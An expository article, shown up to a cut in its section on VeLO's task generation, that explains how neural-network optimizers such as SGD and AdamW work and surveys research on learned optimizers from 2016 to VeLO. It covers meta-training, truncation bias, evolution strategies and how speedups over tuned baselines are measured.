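# Learned optimizers against hand-designed optimizers at scale

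## What an optimizer does and how one can be learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function useful. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting the weights. The optimizers in common use, such as Adam and Muon, are formulas a few lines long that people designed by hand. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network. Researchers train this small network by having it train many other networks and adjusting it according to how well those runs go. The idea dates from the early 1990s and the present line of work from 2016. Hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice, as Huang, Thérien and colleagues noted in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026).

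### Loss, gradient and step

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 3.3 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27, as a geometric average.

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If a weight's gradient is 0.05, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00005. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset would take too long, so each step computes a noisy estimate from a small random sample, called a batch.

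The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight at step $t$, $g_t$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far a given gradient moves the weight. A simple example shows why $\eta$ matters. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, which has its minimum at zero and curvature $a$. The gradient is $aw$, so each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$. If $\eta$ is below $2/a$, the weight shrinks towards zero. If $\eta$ is above $2/a$, the weight overshoots zero by more at each step and training diverges. A real network's loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest direction, which makes progress slow along the gentle ones.

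Momentum is a partial remedy. The optimizer keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along that:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient that stays constant builds up to ten times its size, while one that flips sign every step shrinks to about half. As a result, movement along shallow directions speeds up and zigzagging across steep ones dies down.

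Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), goes further and gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other. AdamW, the version that most language-model training has used, adds a term that shrinks the weights:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1}$$

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1}$$

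The optimizer corrects both averages and then takes the step:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w_t$$

The hatted quantities correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. With Kingma and Ba's default values, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first step would otherwise be about three times too large. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

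Take one weight well into a run, when the corrections are negligible. Its value is 0.5, its stored averages are $m = 0.020$ and $v = 0.0010$, and the new gradient is 0.050. The settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

- The new average gradient is $0.9 \times 0.020 + 0.1 \times 0.050 = 0.023$.
- The new average square is $0.95 \times 0.0010 + 0.05 \times 0.0025 = 0.001075$, whose square root is 0.0328.
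- Their ratio is 0.70, so the gradient part of the step is $0.001 \times 0.70 = 0.00070$.
- The shrinking term is $0.001 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.00005$.
- The weight moves from 0.5 to 0.49925.

If every gradient in the run had been a hundred times larger, the ratio would still be 0.70 and Adam's step would be the same, while SGD's step would be a hundred times larger. This makes Adam's learning rate easier to choose. As Kingma and Ba pointed out, the learning rate is roughly the upper limit on how far any weight moves in one step, so a user can guess the right order of magnitude in advance.

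The term that shrinks the weights is called weight decay, and it keeps them from growing unnecessarily. Software libraries used to implement it by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. This is equivalent for SGD but not for Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the term outside the division and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image recognition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $\lambda = 0.1$ as the typical value for large language models. Decay values can't always be compared directly across versions, because the PyTorch library multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as in the formula above and in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), whereas the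 original formula leaves out the base learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 in PyTorch is equivalent to a decay of 0.0001 in the original.

### Schedules and tuning

Nobody holds the learning rate fixed through a serious training run. It usually rises from near zero over a short warmup, because early gradients change quickly and Adam's averages rest on few of them, and then falls. The commonest shape for the fall is half a cosine wave:

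$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

where $T_w$ is the length of the warmup and $T$ that of the run. A typical current recipe, from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), combines AdamW with warmup over the first 1% of training, a cosine down to zero, and a fresh search for the best learning rate in every experiment.

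A cosine schedule requires the user to fix the length of the run in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this by holding the learning rate constant and lowering it only at the end, so training can continue from any point in the constant phase. In a test from *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on small language models, a decay over the last 20% of the run reached the same training loss as the cosine schedule, 3.125. A 10% decay ended at 3.234, worse than the 3.188 of the run with no decay. This odd result is a reason not to rely on small differences between single runs.

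All these settings are hyperparameters, and finding good values means training repeatedly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eight of them for AdamW: learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$, batch size, and a cap on the size of the gradient. They varied one at a time, kept any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. In one such search on a small language model, doubling the warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. The learning rate can matter far more. Many papers had copied theirs from the published GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing it alone made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

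### Replacing the formula with a network

SGD, momentum and AdamW have the same outward form. Each takes in a few quantities about a weight and returns a change to that weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(\text{features};\, \theta)$$

For SGD, the only feature is the gradient, $\theta$ is the learning rate, and $U$ multiplies the two. For AdamW, the features also include the weight's value and running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\theta$ holds five numbers. In a learned optimizer, $U$ is a neural network and $\theta$ is its parameters.

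*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes a compact $U$ with only 197 parameters. The network has 39 inputs: the weight's value, momentum over three timescales, the average squared gradient, several ratios of these, summaries of the weight's row and column in its matrix, and eleven functions of the step number. These feed into layers four units wide. The network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $a$, and the step is $0.001\, d\, e^{0.001 a}$.

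Such a rule can train a network of any size because it uses the same 197 numbers in $\theta$ for every weight. Only the stored averages are separate for each weight, as in Adam. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) adopted this coordinatewise design in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* because an optimizer connected to all the weights at once would have needed an enormous number of parameters for even tens of thousands of weights. Sharing the rule guarantees only that it will run on a larger network. Whether its steps work well there has to be tested, and most of the problems with learned optimizers are failures to do so.

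The extra arithmetic also takes time. On a single accelerator chip, Metz and colleagues found that a step of their optimizer took 1.13 times as long as an SGD step for an image network with a batch of 128, and 2.39 times as long for a small language model with a batch of two. The relative overhead shrinks as batches grow, because computing gradients takes longer with a larger batch while the time to apply $U$ stays the same.

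### Two nested loops

To find $\theta$, researchers run one training process inside another. In the inner loop, or inner training, a program draws a task (a network architecture, starting weights, a dataset and a loss) and uses the optimizer with its current $\theta$ to train the network for $N$ steps, called the horizon. In the outer loop, or meta-training, the program scores that run, estimates how the score would change with $\theta$, and adjusts $\theta$ to improve the score, typically with Adam. It then draws new tasks.

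Metz and colleagues noted in *Practical tradeoffs* that meta-training is formally no different from hyperparameter tuning, since both search for settings that make training go well. In practice, meta-training has many more settings to find. Random search can handle five but not hundreds, so meta-training has to follow an estimated gradient. This takes a lot of compute, because testing a network's weights takes one batch, while each of the many tests of $\theta$ takes all or part of a training run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, wanted an optimizer for state-of-the-art models but did not have the compute to meta-train on them, so they used small stand-ins. Others have had to do the same, so a learned optimizer is nearly always used on tasks that were not part of its meta-training.

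The score is the meta-loss, and it has two common forms. With $\ell_t(w_t)$ for the loss at step $t$ of inner training and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tasks, they are

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell_t(w_t)\right], \qquad L_{\text{final}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_N(w_N)\right]$$

The weights $w_t$ depend on $\theta$ because the optimizer produced them. Using average loss or final loss as the objective can change which optimizer ranks higher. Suppose one rule gives losses of 4, 2, 2 and 2 at four checkpoints and another gives 4, 4, 3 and 1. The first rule reduces the loss sooner and has the lower average, 2.5 against 3, but the second ends with half the loss.

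Users mostly want a low final loss, but the average loss over a run is the more common objective because it makes meta-training easier, according to *Celo* (2025). Andrychowicz and colleagues observed that if only the last step counts, the earlier steps provide no training signal of their own, whereas an average lets $\theta$ improve on partial runs. In *VeLO*, the largest meta-training effort to date, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used complete runs and scored the final loss. They reached lower losses than training on the average had, but the loss under their optimizer may stall or even rise partway through a run before it falls. Both objectives cover only the first $N$ steps.

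### The hope and three tests

Until about 2012, programs that recognized objects in photographs relied on features designed by people, such as detectors for edges and corners. Networks that learned their own features from data then overtook them. Andrychowicz and colleagues opened their paper with this history and noted that optimization algorithms were still designed by hand. Metz and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they believed learned algorithms would transform training in the same way. They wanted an optimizer that needed no hyperparameters from the user.

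A theoretical argument favors learned optimizers. The "no free lunch" theorems, which concern combinatorial optimization, show that no method beats random search on average over all possible problems, so any improvement has to come from specializing. Neural-network training is a narrow class of problems, and a learned rule might pick up regularities in it that no person has noticed. But a rule can also specialize in the particular small tasks of its meta-training. The analogy with vision is weakest here, because photographs are plentiful and take little compute to process, while a single training example for an optimizer is a whole training problem. Metz and colleagues acknowledged in the VeLO paper that there is no standard way to collect such problems in bulk, and that realistic ones take a lot of compute to run.

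*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes the limited use of learned optimizers to the compute that meta-training requires and to their failure on tasks outside meta-training. Any learned optimizer should be judged on both, and on how much it improves on a well-tuned baseline.

Meta-training has taken anywhere from a few GPU-hours to VeLO's roughly 4,000 TPU-months (one TPU-month is one of Google's TPU chips running for a month). Heavy meta-training can still be worthwhile if enough people use the resulting optimizer. Suppose meta-training takes compute $M$ and the optimizer needs $1/s$ of the compute that the baseline needs to reach the same loss. Each run then saves a fraction $1-1/s$ of the baseline's compute. At $s = 2$, users recover $M$ once they have used the optimizer for runs that would have taken $2M$ with the baseline. At $s = 1.1$, that total rises to $11M$. Savings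 on hyperparameter searches would lower both totals.

Meta-generalization is how well the optimizer works on models, data and horizons unlike those in its meta-training. It can get worse while the meta-loss is still improving. In *Practical tradeoffs*, Metz and colleagues meta-trained their 197-parameter rule on one small image classifier and checked it along the way on a different one. At first the rule improved on both classifiers and beat the hand-designed optimizers. With further meta-training, it kept improving on the first classifier but got worse on the second. The hyperparameters they tuned for hand-designed optimizers on one task also transferred badly to some others. But a person can retune a handful of hyperparameters for a new model in a few runs, which is much less work than retraining $\theta$.

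Gain is usually measured as a speedup, which is how many times more steps or tokens the baseline needs to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues computed it by fitting a curve of AdamW's final loss against the number of training tokens and reading off how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival. The speedup means little unless we know how the baseline was tuned, because a rival that only equals a well-tuned AdamW can look twice as fast as AdamW with the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Optimizers also have to be compared at the end of the run, because Wen and colleagues saw their rankings change while the learning rate was falling.

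How much tuning is fair depends on the user. In 2020, Metz and colleagues distinguished an "off-the-shelf" comparison, for someone trying out a new model with perhaps ten runs, from a "finely tuned" one with a large search budget. An optimizer with no hyperparameters has an obvious advantage in the off-the-shelf comparison. The finely tuned comparison is the relevant one for training large language models, since a developer about to spend millions on a single run can afford to tune AdamW on smaller models first.

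## The first neural optimizers, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the hand-written update formula with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries memory from one step to the next. A separate copy of the LSTM handled each weight. It took in that weight's gradient, updated its memory and returned the change to make, so it could combine past gradients much as momentum does. With two layers of 20 units, each copy stored 80 numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam. Li and Malik took a similar approach the same year in *Learning to Optimize*, training optimizers by guided policy search, a reinforcement-learning method.

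Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained separate LSTMs for minimizing random quadratic functions, classifying handwritten digits (MNIST), classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), and redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. They compared the LSTMs with SGD, Adam, Nesterov momentum and RMSprop, which scales gradients as Adam does but has no momentum. They tuned the learning rate of each hand-designed optimizer and left its other settings at their defaults. The LSTMs beat these optimizers on every kind of task. But the digit network had only about 16,000 weights, and each of its training runs during meta-training lasted 100 steps.

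The digit optimizer stayed ahead when the network had twice as many hidden units, when it had a second hidden layer, and when runs lasted 200 steps. But it could not train the original network after the researchers changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, from the sigmoid used in meta-training to ReLU. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, while ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

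Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, rebuilt the 2016 optimizer and measured the failure. The table gives the loss on the small digit network, averaged over 100 runs. It includes their own LSTM optimizer, RNNprop, which, like the 2016 optimizer, they had meta-trained only on the sigmoid network.

| Activation function in the digit network | 2016 LSTM | RNNprop | Adam, tuned learning rate |
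|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (used in meta-training) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Tanh | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ReLU | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| ELU | 13.51 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

On the ELU network, the 2016 optimizer did far worse than no training, since guessing evenly among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. It also failed on long runs, even on the network it was meta-trained for, where the loss stopped falling after about 400 steps and then rose sharply.

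### Two attempts at a sturdier rule

Lv and colleagues thought the absolute size of the gradient was causing the optimizer to take bad steps. If meta-training uses only the loss $w^2$, whose gradient is $2w$, the ideal rule subtracts half the gradient and reaches the minimum in one step. On the loss $4w^2$, the gradient is $8w$, so the same rule moves $w$ to $-3w$, three times as far from the minimum, and every further step triples the distance again.

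RNNprop received gradients already divided by Adam's $\sqrt{\hat v}$, which removes their absolute size. During meta-training, Lv and colleagues also rescaled every weight of the practice network by a random factor between about 1/20 and 20, so that no fixed step size would work. When they removed their changes one at a time, this random scaling mattered most. RNNprop kept lowering the loss for 10,000 steps, a hundred times its meta-training horizon, although tuned hand-designed optimizers overtook it. Adam did better only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01, so RNNprop would have been a reasonable choice for someone unwilling to tune. On three small image networks, RNNprop beat the best hand-designed optimizer once and lost to it twice.

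In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) aimed to train much larger networks. They reduced the memory needed for each weight by using a recurrent network with only 10 units. To coordinate the updates, they added a network with 20 units for each weight matrix and another network for the whole model. Each higher level received averages from the level below and sent signals back to it. The optimizer adjusted its step length by relative amounts, and each practice run began with a random learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, so the optimizer had to find a suitable step length from the gradients.

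The meta-training tasks were toy problems with awkward features, such as curved valleys, noisy gradients, or gradients that were mostly zero, and none contained neural networks. Most runs were short but a few were very long. The meta-loss averaged the logarithm of the loss, which gives more weight to progress late in a run, when the loss is already small. Meta-training took at least 40 million iterations spread over 1,000 workers.

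The learned optimizer matched tuned Adam and RMSprop on small image networks. Wichrowska and colleagues then tested it on Inception V3 and ResNet V2, two full-sized networks for classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It performed about as well as hand-designed optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but the loss rose again later in training. On Inception V3, the loss settled near 6.5, slightly below the 6.9 that comes from guessing evenly among the classes. With small batches, the optimizer was also much slower than Adam in wall-clock time.

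### Why long runs are hard to learn from

Both 2017 groups computed the gradient of the meta-loss over short pieces of a run. Following it through a whole run causes trouble. Write one step of inner training as $w_{t+1} = F_t(w_t;\theta)$. A small change in $\theta$ alters every step, and each alteration then passes through all the later steps. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss after $T$ steps is

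$$\frac{d\ell_T}{d\theta} = g_T^{\top}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \left(J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\right)\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial w_t}$$

The matrix $J_t$, called a Jacobian, describes how a small change in the weights before step $t$ changes the weights after it. The contribution of the first step contains a product of $T-1$ of these matrices.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked out the simplest case, SGD with $\theta$ as its learning rate. The Jacobian of each update is then $J_t = I - \theta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies a disturbance by $1-\theta h$. If $\theta = 0.001$ and $h = -10$, as on a ridge where the loss curves downward, the factor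 is 1.01. The disturbance grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, and about $10^{43}$ over 10,000 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the influence of an early step shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 steps, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

The huge derivatives reflect real training behavior. Metz and colleagues ran momentum on a one-dimensional loss with two valleys. With low momentum the weight settled in the shallow valley, but slightly more momentum carried it into the deep one. As runs grew longer, the plot of final loss against momentum developed near-vertical cliffs. They also trained a small network with Adam, varying only the learning rate, between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began alike but reached very different weights within 40 steps.

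Backpropagating through a whole run also requires storing or recomputing every intermediate state, and yields only one update of $\theta$ per run. So researchers split runs into pieces, 20 steps long in Andrychowicz's digit experiment, and differentiated within each piece as if its starting weights did not depend on $\theta$. This method, called truncation, biases the gradient because it ignores how the steps in one piece affect the loss in later pieces.

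A run of two pieces is enough to show the error. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the same parameter as used in the first and second piece, and let the losses be

$$L_1 = 2\theta_1, \qquad L_2 = -5\theta_1 + \theta_2$$

Raising $\theta$ increases the loss at first but reduces it later. The true derivative of the total loss is $2-5+1=-2$, so $\theta$ should go up. Because the $-5$ links the first piece to the second, truncation drops it and gives $2+1=3$, so meta-training would lower $\theta$.

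Metz and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. They meta-trained Adam's learning rate on a small digit classifier with 10,000 steps of inner training, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. Using short pieces of the inner training run lowered the learning rate and worsened the meta-loss, while using pieces of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the learning rate and improved the meta-loss. The sum of the short-piece gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so more meta-training on short pieces would have worsened the result further.

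### Estimating the gradient from perturbed runs

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the product of Jacobians by comparing finished runs. The method draws random noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, trains one network with the optimizer's parameters set to $\theta+\epsilon$ and another with $\theta-\epsilon$, and compares their meta-losses. Averaged over $n$ such pairs, the estimate is

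$$\hat g_{\text{ES}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\left[L(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\right]$$

Evolution strategies (ES) estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the meta-loss, averaged over the noise around $\theta$, which smooths out its cliffs. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1, and the runs at $\theta+\epsilon$ and $\theta-\epsilon$ score 2.10 and 2.04. The estimate is $0.1\times 0.06/0.02 = 0.3$, so $\theta$ should go down a little. Runs need no stored history and can proceed in parallel. However, the estimate is noisy because each pair of runs tests only one random direction, and $\theta$ may have a thousand dimensions or more.

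Metz and colleagues combined ES with ordinary backpropagation, also applied to the blurred loss, and weighted each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat g = \frac{\hat g_{\text{bp}}/\sigma_{\text{bp}}^2+\hat g_{\text{ES}}/\sigma_{\text{ES}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{bp}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{ES}}^2}$$

Early in meta-training, backpropagation had about five orders of magnitude less variance than ES. Later it had about twenty orders of magnitude more, and the weighting switched almost entirely to ES. The team gradually lengthened the pieces from 50 steps to 10,000.

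They also dropped the recurrent network. Their optimizer was a plain network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 parameters. For each weight, it took in the weight's value, its gradient, momentum over five timescales and the step number. They meta-trained it only to train a three-layer image network with about 20,000 weights for 10,000 steps on ten classes drawn from ImageNet, and tested it on classes not used in meta-training.

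The comparison was unusually demanding for its time because the main baseline was Adam with eight tuned settings, including learning-rate decay and regularization, chosen from more than 2,000 combinations. The learned optimizer outperformed it on most of 100 test tasks, and the version meta-trained on validation loss also reached a lower test loss. The learned optimizer also did better when compared by computing time, although each step took about 57% longer than Adam's on a GPU. The team calculated those times from measured step speeds instead of timing the full runs.

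But the advantage was fragile. Metz and colleagues repeated the meta-training after adding batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals. The new optimizer beat Adam with only its learning rate tuned, but not Adam with eight settings tuned. When run for 100,000 steps, ten times the length of its meta-training runs, the new optimizer remained stable but did not fully minimize the training loss.

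ES over complete runs gives an unbiased gradient of the blurred loss but allows only one update per run. ES on short pieces updates quickly but brings truncation bias back. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to have frequent updates without that bias. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) work as follows:

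1. Start many copies of an inner training run, in pairs, and give each copy a running total $\xi = 0$.
2. For each pair, draw new noise $\epsilon$ and give one copy $\epsilon$ and the other $-\epsilon$. Train each copy for $K$ steps from where it last stopped, with its noise added to $\theta$, and record the loss $L$ over those steps.
3. Add each copy's noise to its total $\xi$.
4. Average $\xi L/\sigma^2$ over the copies and use the result to update $\theta$.
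5. Return to step 2. When a run reaches its full length, start a new one with $\xi = 0$.

PES differs substantially from truncated ES only in that each copy keeps its own weights between pieces and $\xi$ replaces $\epsilon$ in the average. In the two-piece example, $L_2$ depends on the noise from both pieces. Truncated ES multiplies $L_2$ by $\epsilon_2$ alone, which on average recovers the $1$ but misses the $-5$. PES multiplies it by $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, which on average recovers both, for a total of $-4$. Adding the $2$ from the first piece gives the correct $-2$.

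PES has drawbacks too. When $\theta$ changes partway through a run, the weights in each copy still reflect older values of $\theta$, so a small error remains unless $\theta$ changes slowly. The variance can also grow with the number of pieces. In Vicol and colleagues' test on an image classifier, with 1,000-step runs cut into four-step pieces, PES reached a lower meta-loss than truncated ES and gave more consistent results across starting points. VeLO's training used ES on complete runs the following year. Huang and colleagues still used PES in 2026, adding a buffer of saved states from which later runs could resume.

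### What the trained optimizers contained

By 2020 learned optimizers could beat tuned hand-designed ones on the tasks they were meta-trained on, but researchers did not know how. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) meta-trained recurrent optimizers, which took only the gradient as input, on four small tasks: linear regression, a two-dimensional function with a curved valley, a toy classification problem and digit recognition. Each optimizer achieved a lower average loss than momentum, RMSprop and Adam, which the team had tuned by trying 2,500 settings per task. On linear regression, though, the learned optimizer's advantage came from the early steps, and momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run.

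The researchers froze an optimizer's memory at some point in a run and plotted the step it would take against the gradient it received. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. The curve flattened for large gradients, which limited their effect and amounts to gradient clipping, a standard safeguard. On two of the tasks, the slope changed over time even when the researchers fed in no gradients, so the optimizer had a built-in learning-rate schedule.

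Momentum took more work to find. With zero gradient, the optimizer's memory settles at a resting point, and near that point its behavior is almost linear. Maheswaranathan and colleagues split the linear approximation into independent components, each of which follows

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + \alpha g_t + \text{constant}$$

This is momentum with decay $\beta$. Usually one or two components accounted for most of the optimizer's behavior. In some optimizers, $\beta$ exactly matched the best value found by tuning ordinary momentum, and those optimizers performed no better than ordinary momentum.

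In a less familiar mechanism, a series of large gradients moved the memory to a region where the slope was lower, which reduced the learning rate. RMSprop has a similar effect but produces it differently. The digit optimizer also took smaller steps for biases (the constants added to each unit's input) than for other weights, and larger steps in later layers, although the researchers could not establish that it was responding to the layer or type itself. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found that learned optimizers differed clearly from SGD and Adam but had similarities to Lion, a formula that researchers had found by machine search.

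These optimizers were small and trained on easy tasks, so they provide little evidence about what a larger one might contain. But they suggest that much of the early advantage came from fitting known techniques closely to one task, which would also explain why the advantage disappeared so easily on another.

### Learning the settings and keeping the formula

If known techniques account for most of the gain, learning their settings may be enough. Almeida, Winter and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021). They kept a hand-designed optimizer in the Adam family and trained a 256-unit LSTM to adjust its hyperparameters during the run. The LSTM could, for example, halve the learning rate, double the weight decay, or return to an earlier checkpoint after a failure. The LSTM is therefore a learned controller for an optimizer rather than a learned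 optimizer in the sense used here.

During meta-training, the controller acted between 2 and 128 times per run, regardless of the run's length. This avoided much of the long-horizon problem and allowed reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final loss. The controller's inputs were mostly ratios and rankings, such as the ratio of training loss to validation loss, which look similar for small and large models. Meta-training took just under 512 GPU-days, on tasks that averaged 170 seconds each.

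Almeida and colleagues reported a twofold speedup over AdamW on ImageNet. With the controller, a ResNet-50 reached 72.9% accuracy in 45 passes through the data, while AdamW with a tuned learning rate and schedule reached 71.4% in 90. But AdamW is a weak baseline for this network, as they acknowledged, and tuned SGD reached 74.7% in 90 passes, more than the controller reached in 90. An earlier version of the controller, which adjusted SGD itself, is better evidence for the speedup. It reached 74.8% in 45 passes, so it was also about twice as fast as tuned SGD.

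The system also transferred to speech recognition, which was not part of its meta-training. It did worse than the baseline in only one reported case, a shallow recommendation model that found a suitable item 56% of the time when trained with the system and 64% with the baseline. Almeida and colleagues suggested that the controller had specialized in deep networks.

The largest claim was a 2.5-fold speedup on language models that took up to 300 GPU-days to train, about 150,000 times as long as the average meta-training task. Almeida and colleagues ran the controller once on a smaller language model, recorded its settings for the learning rate, weight decay, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$, and replayed them as a fixed schedule at every size instead of running the controller again. The experiment shows that a schedule found on a small model can work on much larger ones, but it did not test whether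 the controller can adapt during a large run.

The baseline was the training code associated with GPT-3, which Almeida and colleagues called well tuned. Given how much Wen and colleagues later gained by changing only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe, much of the 2.5-fold speedup may have come from a better learning rate, which an ordinary search could also have found. The paper's estimate of a 3.6-fold speedup at 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, is extrapolated from the smaller models.

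## How VeLO was built, what it cost and what it achieved

OpenAI's controller adjusted the settings of a hand-designed formula. A Google team that had worked on learned optimizers since 2017 tried instead to learn the whole update rule. In November 2022 it released VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer". Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO on about a thousand times as many tasks as their 2020 optimizer, using about a hundred times as much compute.

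### One network that generates others

The 197-parameter rule from *Practical tradeoffs* needed little enough compute to run for every weight, but the team found that such a small network could not perform well across many kinds of task. A model's weights are grouped into tensors, such as a layer's weight matrix or its biases. Even a model with hundreds of millions of weights has only hundreds of tensors, so extra computation for each tensor adds much less to the total than extra computation for each weight.

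VeLO runs a copy of an LSTM with 512 units for each tensor. The LSTM's output sets the weights of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, that VeLO applies to every parameter in the tensor. Earlier two-level optimizers, including the one by Wichrowska and colleagues, passed the upper network's output to the lower network as extra inputs, so the lower network needed enough capacity to use them. VeLO's lower network can be tiny because each tensor gets its own version, which changes from step to step.

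The LSTM does not output the tiny network's weights one by one. Meta-training produces a bank of small networks of the same shape, 256 of them by default according to *Celo*, and the LSTM outputs a coefficient for each. If $W_k$ holds the weights of the $k$-th network in the bank and $c_k$ is its coefficient, the tiny network for that tensor has the weights

$$W = 100\sum_{k=1}^{256} c_k W_k$$

The coefficients do not have to add up to one. The factor of 100 keeps the weights at a reasonable size at the start of meta-training.

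The LSTM has four kinds of input:

- **Fraction of training completed.** From the current step $t$ and the planned length $T$, VeLO computes nine values of the form $\tanh(10(t/T - s))$, with $s$ between 0.03 and 1.1. Each value rises from about $-1$ to about 1 as the run passes the fraction $s$.
- **Loss.** VeLO averages the training loss over ten timescales and compares the averages with one another and with their past minimums. The resulting inputs are near $-1$ when the loss is falling, 0 when it is flat and 1 when it is diverging, whatever its absolute size.
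- **Gradient statistics for the tensor.** These are the variance of the momentum over three timescales, and the mean and variance of the average squared gradient, all on a logarithmic scale.
- **Number of dimensions.** This distinguishes a list of biases from a weight matrix, for example.

A small shared network first combines these features across tensors, so each LSTM also receives some information about the rest of the model. The only setting VeLO requires is $T$, which the user has to supply before the run starts. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) later counted it as a hyperparameter in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*

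The tiny network has roughly the same inputs as the 197-parameter rule and the same two outputs, a direction $d$ and a magnitude. The LSTM adds a learning-rate term $c_{\text{lr}}$ for the whole tensor. For a tensor $p$, Metz and colleagues write the step as

$$\Delta p = 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001\, c_{\text{lr}}}\, \lVert p\rVert$$

where $\lVert p\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the tensor's squared weights. (The formula omits the magnitude, although their text says it also affects the step.) Because of the last factor, the same outputs produce a step ten times larger in a tensor whose weights are ten times larger.

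To test VeLO's design, the team meta-trained it and five alternatives on four small image tasks, three times each. VeLO's design reached the lowest meta-loss, so it could fit its meta-training tasks well, but this experiment did not test how well it would transfer to other tasks.

### Generating the tasks

The team wrote a program that generated meta-training tasks by randomly choosing a model family, a dataset, the network's dimensions and other details. The model families included fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, vision transformers, autoencoders, and recurrent and transformer language models. Some tasks consisted of training another learned optimizer.

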